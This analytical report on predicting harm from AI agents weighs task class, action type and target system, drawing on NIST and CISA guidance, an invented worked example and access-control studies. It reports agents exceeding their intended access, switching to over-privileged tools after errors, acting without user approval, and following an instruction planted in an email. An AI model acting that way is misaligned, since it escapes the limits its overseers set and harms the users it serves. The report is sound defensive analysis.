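In the table, the action determines the column and the target determines the rating within it. No single ranking of systems from safe to dangerous works for every action, just as no single ranking of roads works for every vehicle fault. For example, the investigation files are the worst system to leak from, but tampering with the power plant is worse than tampering with the files.

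The method fits agents imperfectly because NIST wrote it for security breaches. An agent that has permission to update doses and enters a wrong one hasn't made an unauthorised change. The patient could still die, so the impact rating is useful even though the error doesn't quite fit the definition of the loss.

### Official guidance on control systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as running dams, treating wastewater and directing traffic. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* contains guidance from cybersecurity agencies in seven countries on using AI, including agents, with this technology. The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these environments. They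 also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

The guidance sorts uses of AI by their level in the Purdue Model, which numbers industrial equipment by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 consists of sensors and devices that move things, levels 1 to 3 contain the systems that control and supervise them, and levels 4 and 5 are business networks. The agencies place language models and agents mainly at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the lower levels. They prefer arrangements in which the control network sends data out, so that the AI system never has standing access to that network. An agent could therefore analyse pump readings with or without such access, but it would have a path to the pumps only if it had that access.

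The agencies apply similar reasoning to testing. They say operators should start on equipment built for tests, then move to realistic systems that aren't in production, possibly with real hardware attached, and only then test on the live plant. Operators thus move to systems where a failure would matter more as they gather evidence about the AI system.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published a broader guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It advises never giving an agent broad access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and limiting agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The second limit sorts tasks by risk and sensitivity, not by kind of work. A coding task could fall on either side of it, and someone would have to look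 at the system involved to decide.

Both documents are good evidence that security experts treat the target system as a major reason for caution. They are weaker evidence that the target system predicts harm, because their recommendations come from expert judgement rather than a comparison of accident rates.

### Critical systems and harmless reads

Many actions on a critical system can't do much damage. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. It reads logs from the company's live systems, posts messages in Slack, and drafts a report afterwards. The logs contain no personal information, and the agent can't edit or delete anything. The worst outcome Clinton's team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a chat channel that was already restricted. Listing the agent's target as a "live system" on an approval form would have made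 it sound far more dangerous than that.

NIST's rule of taking the highest rating can overstate risk in the same way. If a hospital kept its canteen menu on the same system as its patient records, an agent that could edit only the menu would still be working on a system rated high for integrity. Rating only the table or file the agent can edit would fix this, provided the agent can't reach the rest.

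Harm also occurs on systems that few people would call critical. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the agent's user had asked for, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. Most waiting lists would probably rate low for criticality.

### Credentials and connected systems

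A system of little value can hold a password or key to a valuable one. NIST partly accounts for this by requiring password files to have as much protection as the most sensitive user information on the system. Read literally, though, the rule covers only information on the same system, so a test server with invented patient records could hold the password to the live database on another system and still be rated low.

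An analyst can correct for this by tracing what an agent could reach. The analyst lists the systems the agent can open directly, adds every system whose passwords or keys are stored in one of those, and repeats this until no new system appears. Suppose an agent can open only a test server. That server holds a key to the service that publishes new code, which can change the live shop. After two rounds the list includes the live shop, so the agent's worst case is damage to the shop rather than the loss of a test server.

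Such chains can start in similar ways but extend much further in some organisations than in others. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports on two infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to attack them. At the first, the testers broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges across the network and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the second, staff caught the initial attempt.

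Attackers also use AI to look for these routes. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an attempt to get from a Mexican water utility's office computers to its control systems. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no sign that the control systems had been compromised. The people in these cases were searching for a way through, so the cases show that routes exist, but not how often an agent doing ordinary work would take one.

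An agent can also reach a system through another agent. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before the responsible person had arrived, then messaged a second agent that could write code and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached the live system, and Clinton judged that the worst result would have been a code change containing a line from the logs. The first agent still had no access to code itself, but a list of its tools no longer included everything it could affect.

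Tracing becomes harder still when the other agent belongs to a different company. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls cover. For example, a shop whose agent orders from a supplier's agent can't inspect the supplier's systems to complete its list.

When a rating counts every connection, nearly every agent in a company with poorly separated systems gets the highest rating, because nearly every starting point leads to the most critical system. These ratings may be accurate as a worst case, but they don't help anyone decide which agent to worry about first.

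### Mistaking one system for another

Developers want a test environment to resemble the live one, because otherwise passing a test proves little. The resemblance also makes the two easy to confuse, since they may have the same table names, accept the same commands, and differ only in a network address.

Suppose a hospital's coding agent resets a test database before each round of tests. It takes the database's address from a setting, but an earlier step has left that setting pointing to the live database. The agent connects, sees only what it would expect in the test database, and deletes the tables. The operator could cause the same accident by supplying the wrong address, and the agent would then be following its instructions exactly.

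Even a small chance of this can dominate the risk. If restoring the test database takes 10 minutes, rebuilding the live one takes 60,000 minutes, and the agent connects to the wrong one once in a thousand resets, the average repair work per reset is

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 60,000 ≈ 70 minutes

About 60 of those 70 minutes come from the single mistaken reset. An assessor who considered only the intended target would have estimated 10.

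The prediction therefore has to be based on the systems the agent could change, regardless of which ones its instructions name, as the PocketOS deletion showed. A company can make it less likely that the live database is mistaken for the test database by putting a marker in the test database and having the reset program stop if the marker is missing. This would protect the live database from that program, but not from an agent that typed its own delete command.

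### Harm through reliance on output

An agent may affect a system it never connects to, because a person acts on what it reports, as happened in Meta's data exposure. The possible damage then depends on what that person has the authority to do. A plant manager who trusts a read-only agent's report can shut down a turbine, even though the agent can't.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that a language model used in operational technology can fabricate a plausible answer, and an operator who believes it may create unsafe conditions, damage equipment or halt production. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so these checks could become less effective over time.

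Frequent false alarms make operators' reliance on an agent harder to manage. Suppose an agent monitors 1,000 generators for a month, and five of them are about to fail. It detects 90% of the coming failures and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy generators. On average it raises 4.5 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so more than four in five are wrong. Operators who believe every alarm will replace good equipment, but if they learn to ignore alarms, they may miss a real failure. In a fictional assessment of such a system, the agencies list only premature replacement as the risk, though a missed failure could easily be worse.

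Someone defending the target as a predictor could reasonably count the generators as targets, since the agent's advice affects them, but this requires knowing what people will use the output for. The agent's task is a better guide to that use than its read access, as it was for the shop owner deciding which branch to close.

### A limit on severity and a weak guide to likelihood

Ed Roback, then head of NIST's computer security division, explained in Nextgov's *NIST releases draft security standard* (2003) that NIST chose to rate impact because every federal system faces some threat and that threat changes daily. Under the finished standard, agencies are to combine the ratings with information about threats and vulnerabilities. So NIST never offered the ratings as a forecast of how often something would go wrong.

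The target does give a little information about likelihood, but its value can raise or lower that likelihood. A valuable system attracts more attackers, while its owner probably guards it better and lets agents do less on it. Which effect is larger will vary between companies.

For severity the target is more useful, because it provides an upper limit. If p is the chance that a task causes harm and S is the worst harm possible on anything the agent can affect, then

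average harm per task ≤ p × S

If an isolated test database takes ten minutes to restore, the average repair time per task can't exceed ten minutes, whatever the probability p that the agent does harm on a task. If a live database would take 60,000 minutes to rebuild, the average could be anywhere from zero to 60,000 minutes. An upper limit on p guarantees an average below ten minutes only if that limit is below one in 6,000, and the agent would have to complete about 18,000 tasks without harm for us to be reasonably confident that p is that low.

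A harmless target is strong evidence of low risk, but a critical target is only weak evidence of high risk. A harmless target is no longer evidence of low risk if the analyst has overlooked a stored password, a second agent or a manager who will act on the results.

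## Comparing the three predictors on the same actions

A fair comparison of task class, action type and target system requires a set of actions that each have all three labels and a known loss. No public record of agents' work provides this, because the usage figures don't include losses. The comparison below therefore uses invented numbers, which show how the measures behave but aren't evidence about real agents.

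### Two ways to score a label

One measure is the share of variance that a label explains, which applies the earlier split of variance to individual actions:

share explained = Σ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Here xᵢ is the loss from action i, m is the mean loss of all actions, nₖ is the number of actions with label k, and mₖ is their mean loss. The top line is the between-group sum of squares and the bottom line is the total sum of squares. The share is 0 if every label has the same mean loss, and 1 if all actions with the same label have the same loss.

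The other measure is the probability of a large loss given the label. A company picks a threshold, such as a loss it could not absorb in a week, and calculates the fraction of actions with each label that caused a loss above it.

### Two thousand invented actions

Suppose an online shop logs 1,000 actions by a coding agent and 1,000 by a data-analysis agent. Each action is a read or a write, either on a test copy or in production (the live system). Losses are measured in minutes of repair work.

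| Action and target | Loss per action | Coding actions | Data-analysis actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test read | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Test write | 1 | 400 | 90 |
| Production read | 2 | 80 | 600 |
| Production write | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The coding actions lose 400 + 160 + 2,000 = 2,560 minutes, an average of 2.56 per action. The data-analysis actions lose 90 + 1,200 + 1,000 = 2,290 minutes, an average of 2.29. The mean for all 2,000 actions is 2.425 minutes, and the total sum of squares is about 291,450.

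For the target, the calculation goes as follows. The 1,290 test actions have a mean loss of 0.38, and the 710 production actions have a mean of 6.14. The between-group sum of squares is

1,290 × (0.38 − 2.425)² + 710 × (6.14 − 2.425)² ≈ 15,200

which is 5.2% of the total. The same method gives the other shares.

| Label | Mean loss | Share of variance explained | Chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
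| Task class | Coding 2.56, data analysis 2.29 | 0.01% | Coding 2%, data analysis 1% |
| Action type | Read 0.92, write 6.71 | 4.4% | Read 0%, write 5.8% |
| Target system | Test 0.38, production 6.14 | 5.2% | Test 0%, production 4.2% |
| Action and target together | 0, 1, 2 or 100 | 100% | Production write 100%, all others 0% |

Action and target together explain all the variation in loss only because the example assigns the same loss to every action of the same kind. Neither explains much alone. Most production actions are reads with a loss of 2, and most writes are test writes with a loss of 1, so grouping by either label alone puts the 30 disasters with hundreds of trivial actions.

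A write is more likely than a production action to lose 100 minutes, but the action's target explains slightly more of the variance in loss than its type does. The gap in mean loss is about 5.8 minutes for both labels, but the target explains more of the variance because it divides the 2,000 actions more evenly.

Task class does badly on both measures, but it predicts the mix of actions well. In the coding task, 10% of actions touch production and 42% are writes. In the data-analysis task, 61% touch production and 10% are writes. If we score each action as 1 when it touches production and 0 when it doesn't, task class explains 28% of the variance in that score, more than two thousand times the share of variance it explains in loss. The mean losses are close because the coding agent makes twice as many of the high-loss writes, while the data-analysis agent makes 520 more of the low-loss production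 reads.

Task class also becomes more useful when combined with the target. Among production actions, the chance of losing 100 is 20% for coding and 1.6% for data analysis, because a much larger share of the coding agent's production actions are writes. Target and class together explain 14.8% of the variance, nearly three times as much as the target alone. A manager who approves an agent usually knows which systems it will work on but not which actions it will take, so combining task class with the target may be the most realistic way to use it.

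### How much depends on one invented loss

The loss of 100 for a production write is arbitrary, and changing it rearranges the results:

| Loss from a production write | Mean loss, coding | Mean loss, data analysis | Explained by class | Explained by action type | Explained by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 45.0% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 2.29 | 0.01% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
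| 1,000 | 20.56 | 11.29 | 0.15% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

When the loss is set to 10, task class explains more than action type does, and data analysis has the higher mean loss. At 1,000, action type explains more than the target does, and the mean loss for coding is nearly twice that for data analysis. The two classes have equal means at 73, so class explains a tiny share in the original example partly because the loss chosen there happened to be near 73.

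The last row, like the earlier two-class calculation, shows a tiny share of variance alongside a large difference in mean loss. For rare, severe losses, the mean loss and the probability of a large loss are more useful measures than the share of variance, which is better suited to outcomes that vary moderately from one action to the next.

### Job titles and chemical exposure

Occupational health researchers have studied a similar question. Measuring the air each worker breathes is expensive, so hygienists often group workers by job and assume that everyone in a group has about the same exposure. Kromhout, Symanski and Rappaport (1993), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Within- and Between-Worker Components of Occupational Exposure*, tested that assumption on 165 groups, each made up of workers with the same job title in the same factory. They used almost 14,000 measurements from 1,574 workers,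 with at least two for each worker.

For each group, they estimated the range that contains 95% of the workers' average exposures. The top of this range was at most twice the bottom in only a quarter of the groups, more than ten times the bottom in almost 30%, and more than fifty times in 10%. For the median group, their figures imply a ratio of about 4 between workers. A single worker's exposure varied even more from day to day, with a ratio of about 15.

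They also looked for factory characteristics that would identify the more uniform groups. The best one, whether the industrial process ran continuously, explained only 13% of the differences between groups in how much workers varied. They concluded that nobody could tell in advance which groups were uniform, so researchers had to measure the same workers repeatedly. In groups where researchers had chosen the workers at random, the median ratio between workers was nearly 6, compared with about 3 in the other groups. Someone who tested a task class on a few agents chosen for convenience might likewise find it more uniform than it is.

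Other groupings of workers did no better. *Variation of exposure between workers in homogeneous exposure groups* (1993), by the same three researchers, examined groups that hygienists had formed from job title, location and other features of the workplace. Only about 20% of the groups had uniform exposure. *Variability in Workplace Exposures and the Design of Efficient Measurement* (Burdorf and van Tongeren, 2003) reports that studies of bakery, electric power and sodium borate workers supported these results within a year. It also describes a procedure that grew out of this work, in which a hygienist measures the exposure of ten randomly chosen workers over two full shifts each and tries a different grouping if the workers differ too much. A company could test a task class similarly, with repeated tasks from ten randomly chosen agents.

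These results concern the spread within jobs, and jobs can still differ greatly from each other. For *Development of a quantitative job exposure matrix*, Frankel, Flachs and colleagues (2025) fitted motion sensors to 403 women in Denmark, most of them pregnant, in 109 kinds of job. Differences between jobs accounted for 56% of the variance in time spent standing, 51% for walking and 45% for bending forward. Job title was therefore a good predictor, although about half of the variation was between women in the same job or between one woman's working days.

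Job title was a much worse predictor of benzene exposure on Norwegian oil and gas installations. In *Occupational Benzene Exposure in the Norwegian Offshore Petroleum Industry, 2002–2018*, job group explained 31% of the variance between workers on the same installation. But that variance was less than a fifth of the total, so job group explained only about 6% of the total. Nearly two thirds of the total was variation between measurements of the same worker, and none of the recorded factors explained much of it.

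A likely reason for the difference is that standing is part of a baker's work, while the benzene an offshore worker breathes also depends on the wind and the plant's layout. If agents are similar, task class should predict how often an agent writes to a database better than it predicts how much damage a write does. This is only an analogy, and the two studies differ in many ways besides the type of exposure.

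Job rankings may transfer between places better than exposure levels do. Basinas, Liukkonen and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a quantitative North and Central European job exposure matrix*, analysed 12,653 measurements of wood dust from six countries. Exposure was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Denmark and Norway, but jobs ranked similarly by exposure in each country. A harm rate measured for coding agents at one company might therefore be badly wrong at another, even if coding were riskier than data analysis at both.

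Better job estimates do not always change the conclusion about harm. In *Respirable crystalline silica and lung cancer in community-based studies*, Ohlander, Kromhout and colleagues (2024) estimated silica exposure for almost 38,000 people from their job histories, then left out parts of the method one at a time. In their main analyses, the model fitted the lung-cancer data worst without the measurement-based estimates for each job and nearly as badly without the regional estimates, but the estimated cancer risks hardly changed in either case. The version without the measurement-based job estimates still used experts' ratings of each job, so the study doesn't show what would happen with no job information.

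### What the task adds once we know the action and target

In the invented example, task class adds nothing once we know the action and target, because every production write loses exactly 100. Real writes to live systems mostly go well, so suppose instead that one production write in ten loses 1,000 and the others lose nothing. The average production write still loses 100, but action and target together now explain only about 10% of the variance, and other predictors could explain some of the rest.

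One of these is the error rate. Suppose one of the coding agent's 20 production writes fails, and two of the data-analysis agent's 10 fail. The average loss per production write is then 50 in coding and 200 in data analysis, although the action type and target are the same. The overall mean loss becomes 1.56 for coding and 3.29 for data analysis, so data analysis now has the higher mean. This could happen if only the coding agent's changes went through automatic tests. In that case, "coding" would predict fewer errors only at companies that run the tests, and asking about the tests directly would be more reliable.

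An agent's hazards also depend on its contact with untrusted content. Suppose two agents send emails from the same company account, one working from an internal sales table and the other answering customers' messages. Their action type and target are identical, but only the second agent reads text in which outsiders could plant instructions. The label "customer support" predicts this exposure well because the work consists of reading what strangers write, but "coding" predicts it poorly because one coding agent may read only its own company's files while another reads bug reports from the public.

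The task also indicates whether an action fits its purpose. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting an email, which may or may not be appropriate depending on its content, on whether the user wants to remove sensitive messages or clear out rubbish, and on whether the account is for work or personal use. They built a prototype called Conseca that writes a separate policy for each request:

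1. A language model receives the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't see the contents of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions.
2. It writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that people can read. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the agent may send messages from the user's account to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line, and may not delete anything.
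3. Ordinary software checks each command against these rules. If it refuses a command, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

In tests on 20 tasks involving files and email, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, none under a fixed policy that banned all changes, and 12.0 with the Conseca prototype. The tests also included a planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a colleague's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

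This is a small test with hand-written tasks and a single planted message, so it provides little evidence of how often such policies would fail in real use. The design also has trouble when a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, because the model has to write the policy without reading that email.

Knowing a task's purpose helps identify harmful actions, because forwarding the same emails to the same address was right in one task and wrong in the others. But sorting emails and carrying out urgent requests would both count as "email" on an approval form, so the useful information came from the specific request, not its class. *Sapien* (2026) makes a similar argument about payments. Sending money is appropriate when the user has asked for refunds, and theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A general-purpose agent's only fixed purpose is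 to do what the user asks, so a fixed policy must either permit both refunds and thefts or forbid both.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes an intermediate approach. Developers, or language models they use, write policies in advance for the different intentions a user might have when calling the same function. These intentions are closer to a list of task classes, though much more specific than "coding" or "data analysis". The approach works only for intentions that someone anticipated.

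Even a perfect check of purpose would leave some risk, because an agent assigned to remove dormant accounts can still remove the wrong account.

### How Singapore's framework combines them

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to consider all these predictors together. The framework lists factors that affect likelihood and factors that affect impact, its term for severity. The last column below matches these factors to the labels compared here.

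| Factor | Affects | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Task class |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Target system |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Action type |
| Reversibility of actions | Impact | Action type and target system |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Target system |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Task class |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | None |
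| Supply or operation by an outside party | Likelihood | None |
| Complexity of the whole system | Likelihood | None |

Task class appears under both impact and likelihood. The use case affects impact because some work tolerates errors better than other work. The example contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings, and much of that contrast is that one makes payments while the other reads. Task class affects likelihood because a task with more steps or harder judgements gives the agent more chances to go wrong. This is the same difference in error rates described above. External systems also appear under both, since an agent can leak data to them or disrupt them, and hostile material can reach the agent from them.

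The framework separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how freely it decides what to do. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. The framework is illustrated with four versions of a software engineering agent. The most restricted can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them. The least restricted browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features by itself. All four would have the same task class, "coding", so a company following the framework would also have to describe each version's action-space and autonomy.

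The framework gives the factors no weights and describes the list as non-exhaustive, so two careful assessors could rate the same agent differently. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, but the framework includes no data on whether agents that score badly on these factors cause more harm.

One of its case studies shows a company turning similar factors into a decision. Dayos, a business-software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores sorted the requests into three tiers:

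- Password resets, access requests and status inquiries make up 60% of requests. The agent handles these without an engineer, although the user confirms each proposal and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- Another 30% include corrections to how systems exchange data and updates to the chart of accounts, the list of categories a company uses for bookkeeping. The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer has to approve it.
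- The remaining 10% are production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions. The agent doesn't touch these.

Dayos needed three levels of autonomy even though all the requests were IT support, a single task class. Its request types mostly name an action and the thing it affects, as useful labels for coding tasks did.

The tiers also show how hard it is to judge reversibility from a short label. Dayos rates access requests as low-severity and fully reversible, yet it doesn't let the agent change permissions, and granting access normally means changing a permission. The company may mean only minor requests. But if an agent wrongly gave an employee access to the payroll, an administrator could withdraw it in a minute, but by then the employee might have read everyone's salary.

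## When permissions make a task class constrain what an agent can do

If a company gives every agent in a task class the same permissions and enforces them with software, we can infer what an agent can do from its class. The case against task labels has so far treated a class as only a name on an approval form. A defender could reply that "motorway" would be just as uninformative a name if engineers didn't build barriers and the law didn't keep pedestrians out.

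This reply holds only where such permissions exist, and they often don't. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

### From a class to a set of permissions

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) sets out a formal version of the idea. Each task maps to the tools it needs, and each of those tools maps to the operations it needs, such as read or write. The agent receives only those pairs of tool and operation, and only until the task ends. A company could do the same for a whole class. For data analysis at the online shop, the steps might be:

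1. The shop chooses the tools. The agent gets one that queries a database and one that draws charts, but no command line, browser or email.
2. It limits the operations. The query tool accepts reads and rejects anything that would change a table. Such limits can be much finer, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of read-only access to specific rows.
3. It issues credentials to match. The agent's database account can read the sales tables and do nothing else, so a fault in the query tool can't give the agent more access.
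4. It restricts the network. The agent's machine can connect to that database and to no other address.
5. It selects the data. The database is a nightly copy without customers' names or addresses.

What remains is a set R of pairs, each consisting of an action and a target that the agent can still reach. If L(a, t) is the worst loss from action a on target t, then

worst direct loss = the largest L(a, t) for any pair (a, t) in R

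An agent with five types of action and eight systems could present 40 action-system pairs to assess. After these steps, the shop's agent can read one database and write its own working files.

The shop has to work out R from what the controls allow, because a credential can omit restrictions that the policy contains. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the recipient. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible, such as emailing Bob, even if the agent never causes them during testing.

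### Two deployments called "data analysis"

Suppose one company gives its data-analysis agent a read-only copy of the data and no network connection. Another gives its agent a command line and the full credentials of an analyst who can edit shared tables and send email.

| Possible outcome | Read-only copy, no network | Command line, analyst's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rows from the agent's own working file | Yes | Yes |
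| Overwrite a table that several departments share | No | Yes |
| Send personal records to an outsider | No | Yes |
| Open another system with a stored password | No | Yes |
| Report a wrong figure | Yes | Yes |

Both agents do data analysis, and they might run the same model and make the same mistakes. But the permissions in the left-hand column rule out outcomes that take days to repair or can't be undone, except those caused by people acting on a wrong figure. Anthropic (2026) made the same point in a March submission to NIST. A model that follows a prompt injection inside a tight sandbox has failed in the same way as one with broad file access and stored credentials, but the consequences are very different.

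If the first company always uses the left-hand arrangement, its managers can infer a lot about its own agents from the words "data analysis", but not about an agent from the second company. Without a standard shared by all companies, "data analysis" is a mixed class like "A-road" rather than a uniform one like "motorway".

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests a fuller description by adapting the operational design domain to financial agents. The description includes the use case, the data, the operational scope and the consequences of failure, among other things. The task is therefore only one entry among several, although it is fairly detailed, with 52 candidate use cases listed for a single industry. Like a vehicle, the agent should also recognise when it has left its domain, and then stop, refuse or ask for help.

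### Barring data analysis from production writes

In the invented log of 2,000 actions, the shop could remove its data-analysis agent's permission to write to production. If each of the 10 blocked writes then counted as zero loss, the agent's losses would fall to 90 + 1,200 = 1,290 minutes over 1,000 actions. Losses from coding would not change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, data analysis | 2.29 | 1.29 |
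| Mean loss, coding | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Chance of losing 100, data analysis | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of losing 100, coding | 2% | 2% |
| Largest loss, data analysis | 100 | 2 |
| Share of variance explained by class | 0.01% | 0.4% |

The overall mean is now 1.925, and the between-group sum of squares is

1,000 × (2.56 − 1.925)² + 1,000 × (1.29 − 1.925)² ≈ 806

The total is about 195,800, so class explains only about 0.4% of the variance. Class explains so little because nearly all the variance comes from the coding agent's 20 production writes, which are in the same class as 980 coding actions that lose 2 minutes or less. Even if a production write lost 1,000 minutes instead of 100, making the mean loss for coding 16 times that for data analysis, class would explain less than 1%.

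A manager who looked only at explained variance would conclude that the ban had barely made the label more predictive, even though a "data analysis" task can no longer cause a 100-minute loss and a "coding" task still can. As in the original example, large losses need to be measured separately.

Counting a blocked write as zero loss can understate the loss, because somebody may still have to do the work. If a person spends 30 minutes on each of the 10 writes, the mean for data analysis rises from 1.29 to 1.59. The ban stops saving time once each write takes a person more than 100 minutes.

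### Testing enforced rules on narrow agents

The best evidence on enforced limits comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper on symbolic guardrails. These are mostly ordinary program code that checks tool calls against explicit rules and rejects calls that break them, without needing a language model to judge the calls. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

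The team distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools for open-ended tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them. Rules were much easier to write for domain-specific agents. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks the team reviewed, 61% gave the agent no rules at all, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Only five had checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks, and all five tested domain-specific agents. The other 20 of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had no such rules, so a narrow range of tasks makes these rules possible but doesn't ensure that anyone writes them.

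Next, the team collected rules for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged whether symbolic guardrails could enforce each one. The guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks. Language models wrote the medical rules, so a real hospital's rules might give a different figure.

Finally, the team ran the agents with and without guardrails. All the agents had the rules in their instructions.

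| Agent and model | Tasks | Runs that broke a rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, no run broke any of the enforced rules, which was guaranteed because the code rejects every call that would break one. The agents also completed more tasks in every case, contrary to the common objection that restrictions make agents less able to finish their work. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical assistants (p < 0.01), but those for the airline agent could easily be chance (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5). The team thinks the agents probably did better because a rejected call returns an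 error message with the reason, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided. GPT-5 broke far fewer than GPT-4o. But the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it would still hold if a company replaced the model.

The medical test also compared two sets of tools for the same task class. The original benchmark gave the agent two generic tools that could send any read or write request to the records system, and 39% of runs broke a rule. With eight tools that each handled one kind of request, and still no guardrails, 23% did. The narrower tools may also have reduced task completion, which was 59% with them and 64% with the generic ones. Adding the guardrails raised completion to 67%. On 50 further tasks in which the user tried to make the agent break a rule, 78% of runs broke one with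 the generic tools and 62% with the narrower ones, so the narrower tools still left many violations for the guardrails to stop.

Following every enforced rule also makes an agent safe only in a limited sense. Of the 57 medical rules that applied to the agent's behaviour, the team judged 34 enforceable and wrote guardrails for 23. Ten of the others needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each medicine, so an agent could pass this test perfectly and still order a drug in the wrong units.

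### How far a class can narrow permissions

An airline agent's work is unusually uniform. In a broader class, different tasks need different permissions, so a company that sets permissions by class has to grant every permission that any of those tasks needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the effect of this using 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Noyan gave each of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, a risk weight from 1 to 3. An agent with all 15 scored 31.

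In a test on 100 of the tasks, restricting each agent to what its department might ever need removed an average of 27.9% of this weighted access. Departments are fairly close to task classes, and some of them ruled out very little. Engineering kept 26 of the 31 points, and Data and Analytics kept 22. Adding a small language model that read the task description and predicted the necessary permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%, so most of the narrowing came from the individual request. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which describes the same design, gives the example of an engineering agent asked to summarise an internal web page. The agent gets permission only to read such pages, although its department allows twelve other tools.

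In 23% of the test tasks, narrowing permissions this far removed at least one that the agent needed. Noyan had decided in advance that this figure had to be below 10% for practical use, and no version of the language model achieved that together with the required precision. The 84.4% also counts permissions that the agent should have kept, and it measures access rather than harm. These are synthetic tasks from a single researcher, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is large.

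The same data suggest that a data-analysis agent could not do some of its work without a network connection. The invented company's analysts sometimes fetch outside data for their reports, and 28 of the 90 Data and Analytics tasks needed web requests.

Even for a single task, the permissions an agent needs depend on how it does the work. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that can prepare a report either by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Both plans may produce an equally good report, but only the second needs permission to disclose data. A company that based its permissions on the second plan would grant more than the task requires.

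Leaving the broader tools available and asking the agent to avoid them may not be enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios, each offering six tools that could all do the job, three of which had more privileges than it needed. Six of the eleven models used one of the broader tools in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made agents more likely to use them. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 35 others after trying two of the narrower tools and getting temporary errors. The PocketOS and Medicare agents also went beyond their intended access after meeting an obstacle.

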